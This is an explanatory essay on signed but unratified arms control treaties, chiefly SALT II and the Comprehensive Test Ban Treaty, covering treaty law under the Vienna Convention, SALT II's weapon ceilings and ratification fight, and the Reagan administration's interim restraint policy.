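# Signed but unratified arms control treaties, from SALT II to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and what they suggest about AI commitments

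## What signing, ratifying and entering into force each do

Arms control treaties limit how many weapons states may keep, which kinds they may build, or whether they may test them. As a rule, a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Two treaties nonetheless influenced American policy for years without US ratification. SALT II, named after the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union. Both countries signed it in 1979, and the United States never ratified it but observed it until 1986. In 1996 the United States signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions. The Senate rejected it in 1999, but the country has held no nuclear explosive test since 1992.

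The two cases are relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because many promises that governments and companies make about it also lack legal force. It is unclear how well such promises survive a change of government. Comparing them with the treaties requires knowing what a signature, a Senate vote and a ratification each do.

Signed but unratified treaties are common. *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution* (Bradley 2007) cites a compilation of more than 400 treaties that the United States signed but did not ratify between 1776 and 1976. Ratification sometimes comes decades after signing. The United States signed the Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological warfare in 1925 and ratified it in 1975, and took 41 years to ratify the Genocide Convention.

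### From negotiation to entry into force

In the United States, the president controls treaty negotiations, choosing the negotiators, giving them written authority to act for the country and setting their instructions. When the two sides agree on a text, they sign it. Signing shows that a government accepts the text and intends to join the treaty, but it does not yet bind the state to the treaty's terms.

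When a monarch could bind his country alone, a treaty signature counted for more than it does now, because "ratification" only confirmed that his envoy had stayed within his authority. Bradley traces the modern separation of signature from ratification to the American and French revolutions, when the two countries began to leave the decision to ratify until after signature. Through the nineteenth century, American officials repeatedly had to remind other governments that an American signature was not a promise to ratify, and the Europeans eventually stopped protesting.

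The president then sends the treaty to the Senate, with no deadline. The Foreign Relations Committee studies it and, if it approves, sends the full Senate a draft resolution, to which senators may attach conditions. Under the Constitution, two-thirds of the senators present must consent. With all 100 present, 34 can block a treaty. In 1920 the Versailles Treaty won 49 votes to 35, seven short of the 56 it needed.

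The president ratifies treaties, although people often say the Senate does. *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a Congressional Research Service study written for the Senate, explains that senators give or withhold consent and the president ratifies by signing a formal instrument. The president may still decline to ratify after a favorable vote.

The last step is entry into force, when the treaty becomes binding on the states that ratified it. A treaty between two states usually enters into force when they exchange their instruments of ratification, and a treaty among many states usually does so once enough of them have deposited theirs. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs treaties in general, defines a "contracting State" as one that has consented to be bound, and a "party" as one that has consented and for which the treaty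 is in force. A state can therefore ratify a treaty and still not be a party to it, because other states have not ratified.

### Where a treaty can stop

Some treaties never reach the Senate. The Clinton administration signed the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1995 but did not submit it, apparently because it expected opposition.

Other treaties reach the Senate and stay there. The Senate never voted on SALT II. It put off action indefinitely after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and returned the treaty to the president on October 12, 2000, in a package of 17 treaties, almost nine years after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate in recent years has almost always preferred shelving a treaty to defeating it, since a public rejection embarrasses the negotiators and makes the country look divided. Shelving also leaves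 it unknown how the Senate would have voted.

The Senate did vote on the CTBT, with 48 senators in favor and 51 against, but the vote did not dispose of the treaty. A rejected treaty goes back to the Foreign Relations Committee, and a later Senate can take it up again, unless senators pass a resolution to return it to the president. The Senate has occasionally approved a treaty after first rejecting it. In June 1978 a tax convention with Britain won a majority of 49 to 32, short of the required two-thirds, but senators agreed to reconsider and approved it four days later by 82 to 5. A president who dislikes a pending treaty cannot withdraw it without the Senate's agreement, although he can set it aside for his own term by announcing that he will not ratify it.

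Even if the Senate reversed itself and the president ratified the CTBT, eight other states would still have to ratify before it could enter into force. The treaty requires ratification by all 44 states that had nuclear research or power reactors when it was negotiated, as the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will explains in *The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. SALT II required ratification by only two. Of the 44, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed the CTBT without ratifying it, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Tonga's ratification in the summer of 2026 brought the worldwide total to 179, as The Korea Times reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

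### The duty that comes with signature

A treaty has some legal effect between signature and entry into force. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges a signatory to refrain from "acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until the state has "made its intention clear not to become a party". The same duty applies to a state that has ratified and is waiting for the treaty to enter into force, provided that the wait is not unduly long. The article sets no such time limit for a state that has only signed. Bradley suggests that governments might adopt a limit of perhaps three years, after which a signature would lapse.

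The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but has never ratified it, so Article 18 does not bind it as a treaty rule. The State Department has nonetheless said repeatedly that the article reflects customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them out of a sense of legal obligation. Dyllan Taxman, in *Unratified Treaties and the Constitutionality of Signatory Obligations*, notes that the government has acted on this position with SALT II, the CTBT and the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. But several of the standard works that Bradley cites describe the article's customary status as uncertain or controversial.

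A state can easily end the obligations that come with signing a treaty by declaring that it does not intend to become a party. President Clinton signed the Rome Statute on December 31, 2000. On May 6, 2002, the Bush administration wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to become a party and therefore had no legal obligations arising from its signature. This step, which commentators called "unsigning", took one letter and no vote in Congress.

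It is less clear whether a signatory can end its duty without sending a letter. The same administration called the Kyoto Protocol on climate change fatally flawed and said the United States would not participate, but it sent no formal notice. Bradley sees a political motive for such vagueness, because a clear disavowal angers the treaty's supporters at home and encourages opponents of other treaties to demand the same. He thinks it at least arguable that the duty ends only with formal notice. If a plain statement is enough, any duty under SALT II probably ended in 1982, when Secretary of State Alexander Haig told senators that the administration considered the treaty dead and had informed the Soviets. President Reagan's pledge that year not to undercut the treaty would then have been only a matter of policy. After the 1999 vote, politicians also disagreed about whether a defeat in the Senate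 releases a signatory.

### How far the duty reaches

Article 18 does not define "object and purpose". A broad reading requires a signatory to respect the treaty's central terms even before ratifying it. The law professors Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks hold that core obligations bind a state once it signs. Thomas Franck, another international lawyer, went further and said that a signatory may not act inconsistently with the agreement at all. The practical argument for the broad reading is that governments make concessions to get a signature, and a state that took the concessions and then carried on as before would be cheating them.

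Bradley rejects the broad reading, partly on constitutional grounds. Only the president and his agents sign treaties for the United States. If signature alone made the central terms binding, one person could commit the country to them, and the two-thirds vote would lose much of its purpose. Alexander Hamilton argued that it would be unsafe to entrust the whole treaty power to "an elective magistrate of four years' duration". Presidents do conclude some binding agreements without Congress, but mostly within narrow fields such as settling financial claims or recognizing foreign governments. A president presumably could not abolish the death penalty by such an agreement, but on the broad reading he could create an international obligation to stop executions by signing a human rights treaty that forbids them. Bradley thinks the ease of unsigning does not solve this problem, because that power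 also belongs to the president alone.

Bradley's other argument comes from the drafting history of Article 18. In 1935 a Harvard research project on codifying international law concluded that a signatory had no duty to perform a treaty before ratifying it. At most, good faith might sometimes require it not to make performance impossible or more difficult. The UN's International Law Commission then worked on the subject for two decades under four rapporteurs. J.L. Brierly thought the duty was moral rather than legal, and the evidence for it too fragmentary to codify. Hersch Lauterpacht accepted a legal duty, but only to refrain from acts in bad faith meant to deprive the other side of the treaty's benefits. Humphrey Waldock wrote of acts "calculated to frustrate" the treaty's objects. None of these positions included a duty to comply with the treaty before ratification. Bradley concludes that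 Article 18 rules out only acts that would substantially undermine the parties' ability to comply with the treaty, or benefit from it, after ratification.

Two examples show how the readings differ. Suppose a treaty obliges a state to return a collection of paintings, and the state burns them after signing. This is a breach on both readings, because ratification would now be pointless. Now suppose a treaty caps each side at 2,000 missile launchers, and a signatory builds its 2,001st. This is a breach on the broad reading, since the cap is the core of the treaty, but not on the narrow one, because the state can scrap the extra launcher when it ratifies and the other side will still get everything it bargained for.

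Arms treaties can also produce harder cases. In one that Bradley considers less certain, a signatory secretly and substantially builds up its weapons before making the percentage cuts a treaty requires. This might qualify even on his reading, because the buildup can offset the cut. A state with 1,000 weapons that owes a 20 percent cut should end up with 800. If it first builds up to 1,500, and the treaty counts from the date of entry into force, it can make the full cut and still hold 1,200.

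A nuclear test is an even harder case. A state that tests after signing the CTBT can stop testing when it ratifies, much as it could scrap a launcher, but it keeps what it learned from the explosion. Sean Murphy, a lawyer whom Bradley cites, presumed in 2000 that Article 18 still applied to the United States but found it unclear whether this meant refraining from tests.

The narrow reading seems better supported. "Defeat" is a strong word, and the Vienna Convention has a separate article for states that wish to apply a treaty before it enters into force, which would be largely redundant if signature already required compliance. Also, the more signature requires of states, the fewer will sign and the faster they will unsign. But the drafting history is limited as evidence, because one member of the commission recalled that it had been thinking mainly of treaties between two states, and the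 CTBT is multilateral. Taxman, who also adopts the narrow reading, argues that where the parties depend heavily on one another's conduct, even a state's domestic acts may deprive the others of the treaty's benefits.

The constitutional objection is also weakest in arms control. Bradley accepts that a president, as commander in chief, can perhaps bind the country on his own not to test or use particular weapons, "at least for the duration of his administration", if Congress has not directed otherwise. He offers Reagan's SALT II pledge as an example. The time limit leaves open whether the next president would be bound.

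### Political commitments

A political commitment is a public promise, between states or by companies, that creates no legal duty. The State Department described the idea in connection with declarations that accompanied START, the 1991 treaty on reducing strategic nuclear arms. International law does not govern these commitments, and there are no rules on compliance, modification or withdrawal. A state can withdraw without legal penalty, but until then it is expected to keep its word, and other states may respond politically if it doesn't. Governments like political commitments because they leave them flexibility and, in the United States, do not need Senate approval.

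Such promises can last. In 1908 Japan agreed to restrict the emigration of laborers to the United States, on the understanding that the Americans would not pass discriminatory laws against Japanese citizens. The Congressional Research Service gives this arrangement as an example of an informal agreement. The arrangement outlasted four presidencies and ended in 1924, when Congress passed such a law.

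A promise is occasionally more binding than the government making it expected. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France's statements that it would end atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific were legally binding, because France had made them publicly and intended to be bound by them. Critics replied that governments were unlikely to accept that their policy announcements are law.

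An unratified treaty may have no more legal force than a political commitment, particularly after a signatory has disowned it. But it still provides a precise text that the states negotiated line by line. Article I of the CTBT, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints in *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Governments can disagree about how small an explosion those words cover, but they can all judge each other's conduct against the same text.

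Treaties and political commitments differ in precision only by degree, since some treaties are vague and governments sometimes write political commitments very precisely. A political commitment can also borrow its terms from a treaty. Reagan made a political commitment when he promised not to undercut SALT II, but the treaty had already defined the weapons it covered and set numerical limits on them, and Moscow had agreed to both.

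## How SALT II was signed and then shelved, 1972 to 1980

The first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks ended in 1972 with a treaty limiting missile defenses and an Interim Agreement that restricted new missile launchers for five years. A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or mobile vehicle that fires a missile. The Interim Agreement left the Soviet Union with more launchers and the United States with a lead in MIRVs, multiple warheads on one missile that can each strike a different target. Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democratic senator from Washington State, got the Senate to demand equal numbers in the next agreement.

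Negotiations on SALT II began in November 1972. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts an official history of them. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 delivery vehicles (missile launchers and heavy bombers) and 1,320 MIRVed systems, to last through 1985. They did not settle how to treat cruise missiles or whether a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, counted as a heavy bomber. In March 1977 the Carter administration proposed much lower ceilings. Moscow rejected them as a departure from the Vladivostok agreement, and the two sides took two more years to reach a treaty based largely on the 1974 numbers. Carter and Brezhnev signed it in Vienna on June 18, 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later.

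### Four ceilings, one inside another

The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, reprinted by the American Presidency Project, set its widest ceiling on all delivery vehicles. The limit was to be 2,400 on entry into force, falling to 2,250 on January 1, 1981, and each side would have the rest of that year to dismantle the excess. Of these, each side could have a combined 1,320 MIRVed missile launchers and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. No more than 1,200 could be MIRVed missile launchers, and no more than 820 of those could be on land.

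A silo with a MIRVed missile therefore counted against all four ceilings, while a silo with a single-warhead missile counted only against the overall ceiling. A country with 820 MIRVed launchers on land could have another 380 at sea. It could then equip 120 bombers with cruise missiles, but it would have to give up one MIRVed launcher for each additional bomber.

The treaty limited how many warheads each missile could carry, but not the total number of warheads. A new land-based missile could carry up to 10, a submarine missile up to 14, and an existing land-based type no more than the country had already tested on it. The treaty banned additional fixed land-based launchers. Each side could flight-test and deploy one new type of light intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if it had a different number of stages or type of propellant from those already tested, or differed by more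 than five percent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the payload it can lift).

The treaty was to expire on December 31, 1985. A protocol lasting until the end of 1981 covered weapons on which the two sides had not agreed long-term limits. While it lasted, neither side could deploy mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, or land- or sea-based cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometers. The treaty did not cover the Backfire bomber, but Brezhnev confirmed to Carter that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year, and Carter replied that he considered this commitment essential to the agreement.

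### Counting rules and verification

SALT II relied on national technical means, each side's own satellites, radars and other sensors, rather than on inspectors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or conceal weapons from them. Satellites could photograph a silo but could not show how many warheads the missile inside carried, so the negotiators adopted rules that erred toward overcounting. Once a country had flight-tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even those that carried a single warhead. Once a launcher had held or fired a MIRVed missile, all launchers of its type counted too. At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the treaty counted every silo as MIRVed.

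Bombers raised a similar problem because the Soviet Union had 31 tanker aircraft of a heavy bomber type. It agreed to give the tankers visible differences showing that they could not do a bomber's job.

Flight tests were the best chance to learn what a missile could do, because missiles in flight transmit technical data called telemetry. The treaty forbade encrypting telemetry where this would impede verification. It also banned the Soviet SS-16 missile, largely because it appeared to share components with the shorter-range SS-20, and American analysts would have struggled to tell the two apart in the field.

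### The ceilings and the forces of 1979

At the signing, each government declared its forces in every category. The table adds up those declarations, which FAS (1979) reproduces.

| Category | Ceiling | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| All delivery vehicles | 2,400, then 2,250 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| MIRVed missile launchers plus bombers with cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| MIRVed missile launchers | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
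| MIRVed land-based launchers | 820 | 550 | 608 |

By these figures, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 104 delivery vehicles soon after entry into force and a total of 254 by the end of 1981, about a tenth of its force. The Arms Control Association, in *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*, puts the Soviet cut at roughly 270 and describes American forces as below the limits. American forces were below the first ceiling but 33 above the second. The treaty counted weapons in storage, so the United States could have met the second ceiling by scrapping stored bombers.

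The MIRV ceilings required no reductions from either side, which was President Reagan's main complaint in a May 1986 statement (Reagan Library, 1986). He said that in 1979 the United States had 550 MIRVed land-based launchers and planned no more, and the Soviet Union had about 600, yet the treaty allowed each of them 820. Under the ceiling of 1,200, the United States had about 1,050 and the Soviet Union about 750.

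On the declared figures, the Soviet Union could add 448 MIRVed launchers, of which up to 212 could be on land. Since the treaty banned new silos, much of the growth on land would come from replacing older missiles in existing silos. Replacing 200 single-warhead missiles with ten-warhead missiles would add 1,800 warheads without changing the number of launchers.

Reagan concluded that SALT II "codified major arms buildups rather than reductions". This fairly describes the MIRV limits, but less so the overall limit, which required real cuts from the Soviet Union. Reagan was also comparing the ceilings with the forces of 1979, whereas the treaty's supporters compared them with what the Soviet Union might build without them. Because the ceilings were loose, the United States would also have to give up little at first to stay within them.

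### The objections

The treaty went to the Foreign Relations Committee, but the Armed Services Committee held its own hearings on the military implications from July to October (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Summary of Activities During 1979*, 1980). Jackson, who led the opposition on Armed Services, compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

Outside Congress, the most prominent critic was Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I and was a leading member of the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned for a harder line toward Moscow. Nitze focused on land-based missiles, because the Soviet ones could carry heavier payloads and the treaty let Moscow keep all its heavy missiles, a class the United States did not have. He argued that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy most American silos with only part of its force, leaving a president reluctant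 to retaliate.

Alan Platt of the RAND Corporation sets out much of the case for the treaty in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* (1982). It gave both sides equal totals although the Soviet Union started ahead, limited the number and quality of planned Soviet land-based missiles, and left out American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. Defenders could also point to the warhead limits, because a heavy missile could have carried more than the ten allowed. These terms did not make American silos safe, since the 608 MIRVed launchers the Soviet Union already had on land carried enough warheads to aim at least two at every American silo. But the Senate could not make the silos safer by rejecting the treaty, and doing so would have left Moscow free to add warheads.

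Other critics feared that ratification would lull Americans into neglecting their defenses. The administration replied, in remarks quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, that the United States would need all its planned military increases even with the treaty, and many more without it.

John Glenn, a Democratic senator, doubted that the United States could verify Soviet compliance. The revolution in Iran had just forced it to give up listening posts there that monitored Soviet missile tests. In October the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the treaty improved US ability to monitor Soviet forces, and that Moscow could conceal more without it. The White House declared the issue resolved, and Platt writes that many senators were persuaded, though Glenn was not.

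The treaty also had critics on the left. Senator George McGovern complained that both countries would have more than three times as many warheads when it expired as they had before SALT began. Officials answered that Moscow had refused deeper cuts, as NZPA-Reuter reported in *Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates*. McGovern made his vote conditional on a declaration calling for yearly reductions in the next treaty, and the Foreign Relations Committee unanimously adopted the declaration.

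### Why the treaty's price was high

Carter needed 67 votes for SALT II if every senator voted. An early count by Alan Cranston, the Democratic whip, found 40 senators strongly in favor, ten leaning that way, 30 opposed or probably opposed and 20 undecided, according to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*. On those numbers, Carter had to win 17 of the 20 undecided senators. Seven years earlier, the Senate had approved both SALT I agreements by 88 votes to 2.

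In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz attribute part of this difference to the two presidents' reputations. Nixon was a hawk. Carter had spoken in his inaugural address of eliminating nuclear weapons, and he had cut defense spending and canceled the B-1 bomber.

In their model, a country spends a share D of its resources on its military, and its adversary spends a share F. A politician's satisfaction is (1 − D) + g × D/(D + F). The first term is what remains for other uses. The fraction D/(D + F) is the country's share of whatever the two countries are competing for, and g, which is higher for hawks, is how much the politician values that share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the adversary spends 10 percent and the country 15 percent. A politician with g = 0.9 would want to raise spending to 20 percent, while one with g = 0.4 would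 want to cut it to 10 percent even if the adversary cut nothing.

This preference makes a dovish president less credible. Most senators know less than he does about whether the other side will honor a deal, and they can learn little from his signature, because he might want the cuts either way. They therefore look to a colleague who knows the subject and is more hawkish than the president. That colleague can demand concessions in return for an endorsement, usually military spending that the treaty does not limit. Kreps and colleagues call these added concessions the ratification premium. Even when other senators know the president made concessions to get the endorsement, they can learn something from it, since an informed hawk would demand more to endorse a dangerous treaty than a safe one. Nixon also made promises to win support for SALT I, including a new submarine, but these were mostly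 programs he wanted anyway.

Carter first courted Jackson. He kept Jackson's choice, General Edward Rowny, on the negotiating team, but Rowny resigned just before the signing and then campaigned against the treaty. The administration also hoped to win the support of Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, who had helped it pass the Panama Canal treaties. Platt thinks the administration mishandled Baker. Carter campaigned for Baker's opponent in 1978, and the White House turned down Baker's offer to mediate with moderate senators. Baker, who was preparing to run for president, came out against the treaty in June 1979.

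That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on military affairs. Nunn would support the treaty in return for a larger defense budget. In August he and two colleagues asked for real growth of at least 4 to 5 percent, instead of the 3 percent Carter had requested. Carter resisted, made some concessions in October, and announced growth of about 4 percent on December 12. In the model, the president increases the defense budget only if the treaty passes, but Carter announced the increase before the Senate had voted on the treaty.

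### From the Cuban brigade to the request for delay

By this time ratification had been delayed by months. In late August, the public learned that government officials disagreed about whether a Soviet brigade stationed in Cuba since the 1962 missile crisis was a combat unit. The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, found that the affair delayed the hearings and made senators doubt both American intelligence and the administration. Public support for the treaty was already falling. In NBC and Associated Press polls, it fell from 72 percent in April to 50 percent in July and 43 percent in September, when half the respondents were opposed.

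The Foreign Relations Committee nonetheless defeated every amendment that would have required Soviet agreement, and in November it approved the treaty by 9 votes to 6. A crowded Senate calendar, including a tax bill, then pushed the floor debate toward 1980. In December the Armed Services Committee produced a report by Jackson condemning the treaty. Nunn voted against releasing it.

On December 17, nineteen senators, including Nunn, wrote to Carter about their concerns over the treaty and the military balance. In his reply, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (1979), Carter offered to begin meetings soon and said he was confident they could find common ground. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan about a week later.

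On January 3, 1980, Carter asked Senate Majority Leader Robert Byrd to delay consideration of SALT II. The White House said that Carter still believed ratification was in the national interest but that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had made debate "inappropriate at this time". The treaty stayed on the Senate's calendar, as Charles Mohr of the New York Times noted the next day in *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway* (1980), though later accounts often say that Carter withdrew it. Senate Democrats had urged him to request the delay, and one of them told Mohr that they wanted to keep Republicans from claiming to have forced a withdrawal.

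### How close Carter came

Reagan said in 1986 that the treaty was "clearly headed for defeat" before Carter asked the Senate not to act. He had an interest in saying so, since he was explaining why the United States would stop observing the treaty's limits. But he had said much the same in January 1980, that Afghanistan gave Carter a convenient way to avoid losing.

Kreps and colleagues think Carter nearly succeeded. Their best evidence is his bargaining with Nunn. By mid-December Carter had come close to Nunn's figure, and Nunn was reportedly leaning toward ratification. One conservative opponent in the Senate told the Washington Post that he could "smell ratification". *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979), in the FAS Public Interest Report, supported the treaty with reservations and also expected it to pass after a few changes that Moscow could accept. Caldwell believes it would have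 passed if the Senate had voted in the second half of August, although no vote was due then.

The vote counts were less encouraging. Mohr reported that informal polls of uncommitted senators, including one by his own newspaper, had shown a serious possibility of defeat even before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan. Rowny, in an interview that the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers published as *Edward L. Rowny*, recalled about 55 votes in favor. If he was right, and none of the nineteen letter writers was among the 55, Carter still needed twelve of the nineteen. Nunn's support alone would not have been enough, because on the ideological scale that Kreps and colleagues use, he stood slightly to the left of the senator whose vote would decide the outcome. He signed the letter five days after Carter announced the increase.

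Reagan's claim is accurate for the last days of December, when hardly anyone expected the treaty to survive an early vote, but it is too strong for the autumn. The treaty was probably short of 67 votes in the autumn, but Carter was still bargaining with senators who had named their terms or asked for talks. After the invasion, he could no longer win their support by offering more defense spending.

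The Senate had not voted on SALT II when Carter left office. On November 20, 1980, after losing the election, he met Reagan in the Oval Office and, by his own account, listed the advantages of honoring the treaty's terms while ratification was pending.

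## SALT II without ratification, 1980 to 1986

Reagan campaigned against SALT II as "fatally flawed", and as president he refused to ratify it. His administration nonetheless kept American forces within the treaty's ceilings until November 28, 1986, almost eleven months after it would have expired even if the Senate had approved it. Much of the evidence on why the administration did so is new, because the State Department's Office of the Historian published many of the minutes and memoranda on August 1, 2025 (Wilson, 2025, *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter*).

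### From Carter's promise to Reagan's pledge

According to the reference entry *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter agreed to comply with the treaty during the delay he had requested, as long as the Soviet Union did too, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. The two countries had done something similar in 1977, when the SALT I Interim Agreement expired and the American and Soviet foreign ministers each announced that his country would continue to observe it. In *Memorandum From Robert Linhard and Sven Kraemer*, Linhard and Kraemer, who worked for Reagan's National Security Council (NSC), recalled that the two governments had deliberately used different wording so that nobody could take the statements for a binding agreement.

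In 1981 the Reagan administration told Moscow that it did not intend to ratify SALT II, which in Linhard and Kraemer's view ended any remaining duty under customary law. Reagan still made a political commitment to restraint. On May 31, 1982, he said that the United States would "refrain from actions which undercut" existing strategic arms agreements so long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. This policy, which the administration called interim restraint, covered both SALT II and the expired Interim Agreement. The Soviet Union made a similar commitment, as Reagan acknowledged in a 1986 directive that the CIA released as *National Security Decision Directive Consultation on U.S. Interim Restraint Policy*.

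Reagan decided to observe SALT II's limits partly because talks on a new treaty, START, were about to open and he wanted a good atmosphere for them, as he later wrote in *National Security Decision Directive 173* (reprinted by the Office of the Historian). Attorney General Edwin Meese recalled that the decision had also depended on the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, who thought the United States was better off with mutual limits.

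*Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (McFarlane)* pointed out in 1985 that complying with an agreement means observing all of it, whereas a promise not to undercut it might permit departures that a country could later reverse. This interpretation of the pledge is close to the narrow reading of Article 18.

The policy also required little sacrifice at first. McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, wrote that it had been "fairly painless" because the United States had dismantled only aging weapons, such as Titan missiles and Polaris submarines. He expected this to change within months, when new submarines would force the Navy to destroy relatively modern ones.

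### How new weapons displaced old ones

By 1985 the United States was close to two of SALT II's limits, 1,200 MIRVed missile launchers and a combined total of 1,320 for those launchers and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Each new Trident submarine carried 24 MIRVed missiles and each older Poseidon submarine carried 16, so retiring one Poseidon did not make enough room for a new Trident.

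*Nuclear weapons*, a chapter by Arkin, Burrows and colleagues in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists 550 US MIRVed missiles on land and 648 on submarines in early 1986, a total of 1,198. In 1985 the Los Angeles Times reported in *Reagan to Get Options on 2 SALT Agreements* that the seventh Trident submarine, the Alaska, would bring the total to 1,214. Subtracting the 16 missiles on one Poseidon submarine gives the same 1,198. The earlier and later totals in the table are calculated from these figures.

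| Step | MIRVed missile launchers (ceiling 1,200) | Room left for cruise-missile bombers under 1,320 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the seventh Trident | 1,190 | 130 |
| Alaska begins sea trials, September 1985 | 1,214 | 106 |
| Navy retires the Sam Rayburn | 1,198 | 122 |
| Nevada begins sea trials, May 1986 | 1,222 | 98 |
| Navy retires two more Poseidons | 1,190 | 130 |

The Nevada required two retirements because one would have left the total at 1,206.

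The combined limit on missile launchers and cruise-missile bombers was 1,320, so a country at the 1,200 missile ceiling had room for only 120 bombers, and officials in 1985 expected trouble with the 121st. The two retirements of 1986 left the United States ten below the missile ceiling, which made room for 130 bombers, and the 131st put it one over the combined limit. The Pentagon planned to equip 194 B-52s with cruise missiles. Staying within the combined limit would have meant giving up another 64 launchers, the number on four Poseidon submarines.

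Some press reports confused the ceilings. The Los Angeles Times, in *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*, described 1,320 as a limit on missile launchers. Such a limit would not have counted bombers, and the United States would have been 130 below it.

### One submarine, June 1985

Reagan's advisers met on June 3, 1985, to decide what to do about the submarine Alaska. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Secretary of State George Shultz said it would be a great error to give up SALT II's limits. He thought they worked to America's advantage because only the Soviet Union had open missile production lines. He proposed taking the Poseidon submarine Sam Rayburn out of service but keeping it available.

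Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger replied that the Soviet Union could add 7,000 warheads within SALT's limits, while SALT stopped the United States from answering with weapons such as the Midgetman, a small missile then in development. The United States had already used its allowance of one new light missile on the ten-warhead MX. Weinberger wanted the country to set its own limits, as did CIA Director William Casey, who believed that Moscow liked the existing arrangement because it slowed American programs and divided American opinion.

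The military was less troubled than either side. General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the meeting that keeping or scrapping the older missiles would matter little to the outcome of a war if the new weapons arrived as planned. He considered the choice largely political. In *Memorandum From the Acting Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Kelley)*, Kelley had already told Weinberger that the chiefs could accept either continued restraint or independent American limits, and that continued restraint would hardly affect new weapons for two or three years. Paul Nitze, the treaty's leading critic in 1979 and now an adviser to the administration, said the only real decision concerned one submarine and the rest was a matter of presentation.

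Officials told the Los Angeles Times that abandoning the limits could prevent the planned deployment of American cruise missiles in the Netherlands, reduce the chances of a summit and increase opposition in Congress to Reagan's missile defense program. Congress had asked the president not to undercut the agreements before the end of 1985, as long as the Soviet Union did not undercut them either. Reagan wrote in his diary that night that he did not yet have the answer.

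On June 10, 1985, Reagan announced that he had decided to "go the extra mile" (Reagan Library, 1985). The Navy would dismantle one Poseidon submarine when the Alaska went to sea. He would judge later cases one at a time, considering whether the Soviet Union had corrected its violations, slowed its buildup and negotiated seriously. The Navy took the Sam Rayburn out of service in September and began turning it into a moored training ship.

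Conservatives objected both to Reagan's original pledge not to undercut SALT II and to his later decision to go the "extra mile" in observing it. Writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Hamm and Green (1985) argued that Reagan should never have made the pledge, because every way out of it was now politically damaging. Holmes (1985), in *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, also for Heritage, thought it made no sense to destroy expensive submarines for an unratified agreement that the Soviet Union was violating. He did not call for an immediate exit, but wanted American compliance to be proportionate to Soviet compliance.

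Opponents also had a legal argument, because American law restricts the executive's power to commit the country to arms limits without a treaty or legislation. Linhard and Kraemer noted that a suit on this subject, which they associated with Senator Ernest Hollings, had bothered the president.

### The dispute over Soviet compliance

The most serious American charge concerned the SS-25, a mobile missile with one warhead. The Soviet Union had declared another missile, the SS-24, as its one permitted new type, and Washington said the SS-25 was a second new type. The official Soviet news agency Tass replied that the SS-25 was an old missile, the SS-13, modernized within the treaty's rules, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

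The treaty's five percent rule for telling new missiles from old ones applied to the SS-25. Gertz (1986), describing an American government report, wrote that the SS-25 could carry 50 percent more warhead weight than the SS-13. If so, the difference was ten times what the treaty allowed. But the comparison depended on intelligence estimates of both missiles that outsiders could not check.

In early 1987 Reagan wrote in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, reprinted by the Office of the Historian, that Soviet encryption of missile test telemetry was almost total and impeded verification. SALT II banned encryption only where it impeded verification, so the two governments could argue about how much data the other side needed. *National Security Decision Directive 227*, in the same collection, shows that in May 1986 Reagan had secretly told the Pentagon to preserve the option of encrypting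 American tests, except those of the new Trident missile.

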